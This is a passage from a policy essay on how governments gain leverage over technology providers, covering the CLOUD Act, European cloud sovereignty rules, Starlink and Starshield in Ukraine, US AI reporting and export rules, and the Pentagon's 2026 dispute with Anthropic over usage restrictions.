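A provider can ask a U.S. court to cancel an order for a customer's data if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if complying would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Germany has no such agreement, so a company protecting a German customer must rely on courts' general willingness to consider foreign law.

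Prosecutors got a new warrant under the CLOUD Act for the emails Microsoft stored in Dublin, and in April 2018 the Supreme Court ordered the case over the original warrant dismissed because there was nothing left to decide.

Congress quickly got what it wanted. The government might have won the same result in court, since most judges outside New York were already siding with it and the Supreme Court might have too. But a court victory would not have produced the agreements with other countries.

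### Why the CLOUD Act worked and the subsidies did not

The CLOUD Act required very little of the companies, which already held the data, could copy it, and had departments that answered warrants every day. Cloudwatt's founders, by contrast, had to build something new and then persuade people to buy it.

The companies also wanted a law. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft publicly supported the bill in February 2018, while civil liberties groups opposed it. Microsoft had never objected in principle to giving police data, but American courts were ordering it to produce files that European law might forbid it to hand over. A clear rule with a way to raise conflicts was better for it than fighting case by case. The Act is therefore only partly an example of steering, because the companies would have chosen some of it themselves.

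The deeper reason is that the Act made use of the market's concentration, whereas the French and German projects had to overcome it. Because most of the world's cloud customers had already chosen American companies, one American law could reach the data they stored in Dublin and Frankfurt. The companies were subject to that law as long as they remained American. Customers could switch providers, but few thought the risk of an American warrant justified rebuilding their systems.

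The Act may affect businesses less than the debate about it suggests. Amazon says that since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. Most warrants concern individuals' accounts. But the US government still has the legal power to demand such data. In June 2025, Microsoft's French legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French agreement, though he added that this had never happened.

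European governments object to this power but also want it themselves. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it.

### Knowing who rents the computers

American officials have found it harder to control who uses cloud services. Foreign hackers often rent servers in the United States, because the NSA is not normally allowed to spy on computers there and the FBI needs time to get a warrant. The hackers may have moved on by the time the FBI gets one.

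On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks must. President Biden later added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models. The department published a proposal three years after Trump's order. It would require a provider to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, make sure its foreign resellers did the same, and report on its checks every year. The department could also order providers to restrict accounts from a particular country or person.

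Cloud companies objected that the checks would be expensive and would drive honest foreign customers to providers elsewhere, and that a competent spy would use a stolen identity. The objection about stolen identities is the stronger one. Amazon and Microsoft already know how their customers pay, but a hacker who can break into a bank can probably produce a false passport. Banks' checks don't stop all money laundering either, but they slow it and leave records, and the department could reasonably have hoped for the same.

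Public comments closed in April 2024. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he cancelled Biden's order but left his own in place. The department has not issued a final rule, so providers still have no duty to check their customers under Trump's order, nearly six years after he issued it.

Renting also opens a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that cannot buy these chips can rent time on them in a data centre in Virginia or Malaysia, so that only instructions and results cross the border. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had not traditionally treated remote use of an American service as an export.

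In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export licensing to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but died in the Senate, and the new one was still not law in June 2026. That month, without the new law, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign users after a warning that reportedly came from Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier.

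The bill has a better chance of working than the identification rule would alone, since a large buyer of AI computing is harder to hide than a hacker with one server. But like the rule, it depends on providers knowing who their customers are, and a provider that believes a Chinese customer is Singaporean will not know to refuse it. The House bill would also do nothing about Chinese providers, who can rent out whatever chips they have.

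### Europe's sovereignty rules

The EU has several laws that bear on cloud dependence. Its data protection law restricts handing personal data to a foreign court without an international agreement. The Data Act requires providers to make switching easier, and banks must manage the risk of relying on outside suppliers. France goes further with a security certificate, SecNumCloud, that limits foreign ownership. France wanted the EU's planned cloud certificate to include a similar level, but the Assemblée nationale records that the scheme, which the EU has not yet adopted, will leave sovereignty out.

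European officials worry about losing access to cloud services as well as about keeping their data secret. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The case left European governments wondering what would happen to a ministry under US sanctions.

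On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Its explanatory text cites foreign laws that mandate access to data and the risk that a decision abroad could interrupt services. The proposal would sort public-sector uses of the cloud into four levels. The requirements below come from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), and the shares are the Commission's estimates, as given in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

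| Level | Main requirements | Share of public uses | Can American companies qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | 70% | Generally, with what they sell now |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, a security certificate, and safeguards against foreign access and sanctions | 20% | Possibly, if they can prove there is no foreign interference |
| 3 | European ownership and control, unless the Commission exempts a country | 9% | Not at present |
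| 4 | European control of the software as well, with no exemptions | 1% | No |

The shares are based on conversations with only three public authorities, so they could be far off. If they are roughly right, American companies could compete for up to 90% of public uses. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the CLOUD Act, which was passed to obtain emails stored in Dublin, made level 3 very difficult for American companies. They would thus lose some European government business because of the act, though not much.

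The Commission wants European providers to have 30% of the market by 2035, but its most optimistic scenario shows 17%. Agence Europe presents this as an embarrassment, though the figures do not conflict if the scenarios are forecasts of what would happen without the law, as they appear to be. In that case, the law would have to supply nearly all of the growth, and it mostly affects public buyers. A separate rule would give bidders credit for European research and components, but the suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120.

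CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, called the law discriminatory and said it risked severe market fragmentation (Peters 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). CISPE, an association of European providers, objected for the opposite reason, warning that the law would increase dependence on American technology (MLex, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). That could well happen if small firms struggle to afford the certificates and audits while Microsoft does not.

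Irion (2026) makes the more detailed criticism in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a study written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future. Public bodies could demand the higher levels only for work that helps to preserve public order, so the rules might limit how much sovereignty a cautious city council can ask for. Level 2 would allow "sovereign cloud" services that American companies run with European partners. The Commission would decide which countries to exempt from level 3, so a future American administration could press it for an exemption. Irion concludes that the law would probably preserve the status quo.

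Members of the European Parliament backed the law's aims in November (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026), but Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text.

European public bodies have begun to buy cloud services from suppliers led by European companies. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that the Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts in April 2026, to groups led by companies in Luxembourg, Belgium, Germany and France. The Dutch government signed an agreement with StackIT, the German company among them. Nextcloud, a German maker of office software, says demand has grown fivefold since Trump's second term began. In 2012, by contrast, France funded suppliers but did not buy their services. The sums are still small. The Commission's contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, and at the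 2025 rate American companies invest that much in European facilities in less than two days.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Governments that depend on a cloud company are also subject to its terms of service. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and much of the archive was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

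Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of Israel's military using its products to harm people in Gaza. It now hired a law firm to review the matter again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

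The review relied on Microsoft's business records, such as how much storage the unit used and where, and not on the customer's files, which Microsoft had promised to keep private. A cloud company may therefore not know what a government does with its service until somebody else finds out. In this case journalists had found out from leaked documents and interviews, and Microsoft employees had been protesting for months.

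Microsoft's decision was a rare case of a large American technology company withdrawing a service from a military customer because of how the customer was using it. It does not seem to have stopped the surveillance, since a customer with money and a few weeks' warning could find another supplier. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

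In 2021 Israel signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon for the whole government. According to documents that the Guardian described in October 2025, the contract forbids the companies to suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. The documents also say that if a company gave Israeli data to another country's authorities under a gagging order, it would secretly alert Israel by making a small payment whose amount corresponded to that country's telephone code. Both companies denied evading any legal obligation. If the documents are accurate, Israel used its purchasing power to keep its suppliers from cutting it off and to get some warning of orders like those under the CLOUD Act, though no contract could excuse Google or Amazon from obeying an American court.

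## Starlink and the governments that depend on it, 2019–2026

The Israeli unit that lost its Microsoft storage could move its recordings to another company's data centre. Ukraine's army has no comparable alternative to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, because no rival offers as much capacity through such small, cheap antennas. The Pentagon has nearly as little choice when it needs a rocket.

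### Eleven thousand satellites

Satellites in geosynchronous orbit, like the ones Comsat bought, are so far away that a message and its reply take about half a second to travel. Starlink's satellites fly about 550 kilometres up, which cuts the delay to a small fraction of that. Like Telstar, they soon pass out of view, and each covers such a small area that the service needs thousands of them. The customer's antenna, about the size of a pizza box, switches its beam from one satellite to the next. The satellites pass the traffic to a ground station, sometimes by laser through other satellites.

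SpaceX manages coverage in hexagonal cells and can tell where each terminal is and how fast it is moving. It can therefore cut service to an area, an account, or any terminal moving faster than a set speed.

SpaceX survived its early years partly because NASA gave it a $1.6 billion cargo contract in December 2008, when it was close to bankruptcy. It first landed a booster from an orbital launch in December 2015 and was routinely reusing boosters by 2017. It began launching Starlink satellites in 2019 and opened the service in 2020. Rivals had to buy launches at market prices, often from SpaceX, which could launch its own satellites at cost. SpaceX reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), that it had launched more than 80% of all mass sent into orbit each year since 2023.

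At the end of September 2026, Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers and 11,100 satellites, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. Those satellites were roughly two-thirds of all active satellites. In 2025, SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the US national security launch programme, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

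The Pentagon has tried to keep a second launch supplier. In April 2025 it divided $13.5 billion of future launches among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Blue Origin. But Roulette and Taylor report in *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts* that it had already moved some earlier missions from ULA to SpaceX because ULA's new rocket was late. SpaceX won about 60% of the new missions, and Musk remarked that all his competitors together could not yet deliver the other 40%.

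### Who switched off what in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and a cyberattack that Western officials attribute to Russia disrupted another satellite operator. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, appealed to Musk on social media, and SpaceX switched Starlink on there within hours. SpaceX donated the first terminals. Poland, Germany, the United States and others sent more, and Ukraine had received over 50,000 by April 2025.

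The US government wanted Ukraine connected, but at first it had no general contract that obliged SpaceX to keep Starlink running. Two episodes from September 2022 show the consequences, and people often confuse them.

The Crimean episode began with a planned Ukrainian attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage near the coast because he feared nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Musk also said that US sanctions barred him from serving Crimea without government approval and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch coverage on, so by his account the government could have directed him but did not try.

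The other episode occurred during the counteroffensive around Kherson. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted in Daily Asian Age, cites three people familiar with an order from Musk to cut coverage there. They said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One dated this to 30 September and the others to around that time. A Ukrainian military official said that drones went dark and that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later took the town and Kherson itself.

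SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without identifying an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The outage itself is hard to doubt, because news media reported it at the time and Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon for an explanation. The evidence that Musk ordered it is weaker, because it comes from three anonymous people. Some senior American officials shared his fear of escalation, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone in the government spoke to him about the shutdown.

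SpaceX asked the Pentagon in September 2022 to take over the cost of Starlink service in Ukraine, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the following year. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink for attacks and had taken steps to prevent it.

The Pentagon responded by buying Starlink service for Ukraine. It confirmed the contract in June 2023, as SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) notes, but kept the terms secret. The New York Times reported the next month that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. If so, the purchase solved the problem of 2022 for a small number of important users and moved the power to switch off their terminals from Musk to the US government.

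### The quarrel between Trump and Musk

Musk advised President Trump in the first months of 2025, then attacked the president's spending bill. On 5 June Trump proposed ending the government's contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately", as Senator Elizabeth Warren recounted in a letter about the country's dependence on him. Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, but lawyers at NASA still felt they had to consider whether it counted as notice that he was ending the contract.

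The government took longer to examine whether it could carry out its own threat. On 9 June the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for a "scorecard" on each SpaceX contract, giving its value and whether a competitor could do the work. Officials concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of the contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can't Quit Elon Musk's SpaceX* reported that only a few seemed open to further scrutiny. The Pentagon also considered giving SpaceX a smaller role in Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, which was easier to consider because the system did not yet exist.

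Both men were threatening to damage something they needed. SpaceX would have lost its largest customer, and NASA would have lost its transport for astronauts. The government had the stronger legal position, since it can cancel contracts at its convenience and bar a company from new ones. But using those powers would have hurt the armed forces immediately, while SpaceX would still have had revenue from millions of Starlink subscribers.

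SpaceX kept its main contracts, and the government bought more. In the second quarter of 2026 the company reported over $6 billion in multi-year contracts for Starshield, its service for governments, according to XTB (2026). Trump's threat therefore did not reduce the government's dependence on SpaceX. It may have worked better as a warning to Musk, who was again on good enough terms with Trump to join his business delegation to China in 2026.

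### Licences that officials have not used this way

SpaceX also needs licences from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch rockets and from the FCC to use radio frequencies. Both agencies have acted against the company. The FAA proposed fines of about $633,000 in September 2024 for alleged breaches of launch licences. The FCC refused SpaceX an $886 million rural internet subsidy that the company had provisionally won in 2020, but Starlink continued to grow without it.

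But neither agency is publicly known to have used a licence to tell SpaceX whom to serve or what uses to allow. A threat to stop the company's launches would have been hard to believe, because stopping them would also have kept most of the Pentagon's large satellites from reaching orbit.

In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge froze Starlink's accounts in the country to collect fines owed by X, Musk's social network, and ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink said it would not block the site but complied within days. Like Britain with Apple, Brazil could make a foreign company change its service to the country's own residents, and complying did the company little harm elsewhere.

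### Shutting out Russian terminals

SpaceX does not officially sell Starlink in Russia, but by 2024 Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that intermediaries had bought in other countries. At the end of 2025, the troops began mounting the terminals on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Jammers near the target had little effect on these drones because they took their instructions from satellites overhead. One Russian unit used such drones against moving vehicles on the main supply road in western Donbas.

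In early 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and SpaceX agreed on two measures:

- Only terminals on a Ukrainian "whitelist" would work in the country. Civilians could register theirs at a local government office, and soldiers through a secure military system.
- Ordinary terminals would lose their connection above a set speed, which would make them much less useful on drones. Ukraine's own drones could keep flying fast because they had access to Starshield.

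On 1 February Musk wrote that the steps seemed to have worked. *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said Russian assaults had fallen in some areas, though Ukrainian officers had an interest in saying so. *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026) offers a more telling detail from a deputy battalion commander near Lyman, who said Russian drone pilots now had to pass information by radio, where he could intercept it. He expected them to expand their own substitutes in time.

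The measures blocked a Russian use of Starlink, at least for a while. SpaceX had little reason to resist, since it had never meant to sell to the Russian army. But reports of Russian terminals had been circulating for about two years, so its willingness to cooperate does not seem to have been enough to stop their use until the drones appeared.

### The White House slows Starshield

Starshield includes dedicated satellites that the Pentagon has bought, among them a spy network for the National Reconnaissance Office, and a communications service that uses the Starlink constellation as its backbone. The government controls who may use the service and how, but it relies on satellites that SpaceX owns.

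On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian commanders reported that drones with Starshield terminals were losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. This happened while Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, strikes he blamed for high energy prices before the November elections.

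The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reported that two American officials and a Western one told Reuters the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", which does not rule out a request by somebody else. Musk wrote that the military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that he also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole".

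Ukraine got full speed back after the cap had lasted ten days. In November, as American negotiators met Vladimir Putin, Ukraine reported the same limit along the whole front. Ukrainian officials saw this as pressure to accept Russian terms. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) quoted SpaceX as saying there had been "no change". SpaceX told Ukraine that any trouble was technical. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a sharp cut-off at the same speed as in October. On 24 November, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky had said the limits were still in place.

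A drone limited to 160 kilometres an hour cannot catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, some of which can fly at up to 600. Katola (2026) reports in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* that one Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the November cap.

If the officials' account of October is right, the cap is the clearest case of the US government directing how SpaceX's network works, and it took effect within days at most. Without an order, the drones would presumably have kept flying, since SpaceX had allowed it for months. The government did not need to revoke a licence or cancel a contract, because it was already the customer and could ask for less service. It is less clear that the cap got the White House what it wanted from Ukraine.

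### An AI company inside a rocket company

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and had already absorbed X. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, in an offering that was to leave Musk with about 82% of the votes.

The merger has probably weakened the government's leverage as a customer. *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that federal work supplied 25.2% of SpaceX's revenue in 2023 and 20.9%, or about $3.9 billion, in 2025. These figures include X's and xAI's revenue from the dates they came under Musk's common control, so the federal share of rocket and satellite revenue alone would be higher. In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer in its own dispute with the Pentagon, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX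 not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Over a year, that would be nearly four times what the government spent with SpaceX in 2025.

The government may also have to compete for rockets. According to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), a retailer's blog post, SpaceX wants to put AI data centres in orbit and reserves the right in its prospectus to give its own payloads priority. The Defense Production Act lets the Pentagon require suppliers to fill its orders first, so the clause is more a warning of possible competition than a way for SpaceX to escape government control.

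SpaceX has more to lose than before. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while Starlink and related services earned $4.4 billion, so trouble over radio frequencies would now threaten the money that supports its AI. The company also depends on imported chips and is exposed to any rules Washington makes for AI developers. But SpaceX launches the Pentagon's satellites, which would make it harder for officials to punish the company over its AI business.

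### What other governments are building

Musk's quarrels have done more to promote alternatives to Starlink than any European official could. In March 2025 he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. Poland was then paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's terminals. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable, and Musk told him to be quiet.

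OneWeb, with more than 600 satellites, is the only European network already in service. Britain and the Indian company Bharti bought it out of bankruptcy in 2020 for $1 billion, and it later merged with the French operator Eutelsat. In 2025 France led a €1.5 billion capital increase, in which Britain also took part, and became Eutelsat's largest shareholder. In April that year OneWeb had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine, compared with Starlink's 50,000.

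The EU's project, IRIS², is more ambitious and much slower. In December 2024 the Commission signed a 12-year contract with a group led by Eutelsat, SES of Luxembourg and Hispasat of Spain. The contract called for about 290 satellites, with full service planned for 2030. Public bodies would pay €6.5 billion of the €10.6 billion cost. Governments would get secure capacity that Washington could not slow down, but far less of it than Starlink provides. In September 2025 Germany announced that it would spend €35 billion on military space systems by 2030, including satellites for its own armed forces.

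Ukraine has begun launching its own communications satellites, but its officials accept that the planned network will not come close to replacing Starshield. China is building several constellations, including Spacesail's, and has launched far fewer than the thousands of satellites it plans. Amazon plans about 7,700 satellites for its Leo service, according to Outlook Business. Leo would let customers stop depending on Musk, though they would still depend on the US government.

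Any replacement for Starlink also needs a steady supply of launches, because satellites this low last only about five years. OneWeb used Russian rockets until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and then had to turn to SpaceX, among others. According to SatNews, a SpaceX rocket was due to launch Eutelsat's next 32 replacement satellites on 30 November 2026.

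## AI reporting rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2023–2026

Unlike a SpaceX launch, AI training is hard to observe, because it happens inside data centres and looks from outside like any other computing. In 2023 officials in Washington had no reliable way to find out which companies were training which models, so their first compulsory measure for frontier AI required companies to provide information.

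### The reporting order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its compulsory part rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry. Besides giving the Pentagon's orders priority with suppliers such as SpaceX, the Act lets the Commerce Department question companies about what they can produce. (The department's 2014 survey of satellite suppliers used this power.)

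The order required a company to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need roughly three months to perform that many. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about a fifth as many operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, because officials feared that such a model might help somebody design a pathogen.

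Companies above the line had to tell the department three things:

- what they were training and how they protected the work from intruders
- who held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how they guarded them
- how the model had done in "red-team" tests, in which people try to make it do something dangerous

The order used computation as its measure because officials can count it in advance, whereas no one can test a model for danger before it is trained. The measure is crude because engineers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing.

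The department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and in September proposed making the reports quarterly. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

The department has not published the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned. Officials probably learned more about plans and security than about dangerous models, because hardly any model had reached the threshold. The first publicly known model that clearly passed it, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month after the revocation.

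Officials would have received some of the same information without the order. Leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share what they found. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine new models before release. The order mainly added a duty for companies that might not volunteer. That duty lasted less than 15 months because it depended on a presidential order and Congress never wrote it into law.

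### The rule on model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help or permission. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that put the weights of the most powerful models under export control for the first time. The rest of the rule, which was longer and more contentious, limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy.

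The export control on model weights covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in 18 closely allied countries could receive the weights without a licence, and officials expected to refuse most other applications. The rule exempted any model whose developer had published its weights, and any unpublished model weaker than the best published one. Exempting weaker models was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. But it also meant that a foreign developer could narrow the American control by publishing a stronger model.

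Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Nvidia criticized the chip limits, and the European Commission objected that the rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the restricted group. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its officers not to enforce it.

The weights control never bound anyone. It would probably have changed little in its first year, because American developers had no plans to send their best weights to China and a licensing requirement would not have stopped theft. It might have made companies more careful about which foreign data centres held copies. Officials did not abandon export law, and in June 2026 they used it against Anthropic.

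### What Anthropic sold to the Pentagon

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was over terms of use. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a lawsuit in the Northern District of California in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin reviewed the documents in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared the company to support top-secret work. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and that summer it made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

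Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

These were promises in a contract, and no technical controls enforced them. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's permission to use Claude for purposes it was already physically able to use it for, though Claude's training might have made it refuse some requests.

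### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording, in a memorandum that contained the line "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

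Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. Limiting surveillance to lawful uses would therefore give little protection, because the law permits much data collection that was harmless only while nobody had the staff to read it all.

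The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful missions to carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best argument, since commanders would not want to have to call a supplier during an attack. It is an argument for switching to another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help with.

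Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

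The two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as too dangerous to have and the other as too important to lose.

### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic to comply?

Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report information, whereas Hegseth was threatening to use it to set the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude. *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, says the Act could in theory let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms.

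Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would have been hard to defend in court. The act's priority power lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders for things a company already sells. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if it does not supply the item, though the department can override these exceptions in some emergencies. Anthropic would have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms, and the Pentagon that it wanted the same product with a clause removed. No court has decided the question, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

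If the Pentagon had won, it could have used the version of Claude it already had, but a court order would not have made Anthropic's engineers do good work on a better model for autonomous weapons.

### The designations

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

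Taken literally, the ban could have closed Anthropic, because Amazon and Google supply it with computing power and both are Pentagon contractors. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors' outside business with the company.

On 2 March Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

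Hegseth relied on two laws, which is why the dispute went to two courts.

| | Defence procurement law, written in 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or tampering it covers | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What Hegseth could do | Exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems | Exclude a supplier's products from the department's information systems |
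| Main safeguards | He must find that milder measures would not work, and explain this to Congress | The supplier gets notice and a chance to reply, which an agency can delay in urgent cases |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

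No company had ever been publicly designated under the 2010 law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. On 2 March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) dismissed Hegseth's announcement as political theatre in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*. They were right about the 2010 law, but the designation under the 2018 law has held so far.

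### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She thought the 2010 law concerned covert sabotage, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic, by contrast, had openly refused a contract term.

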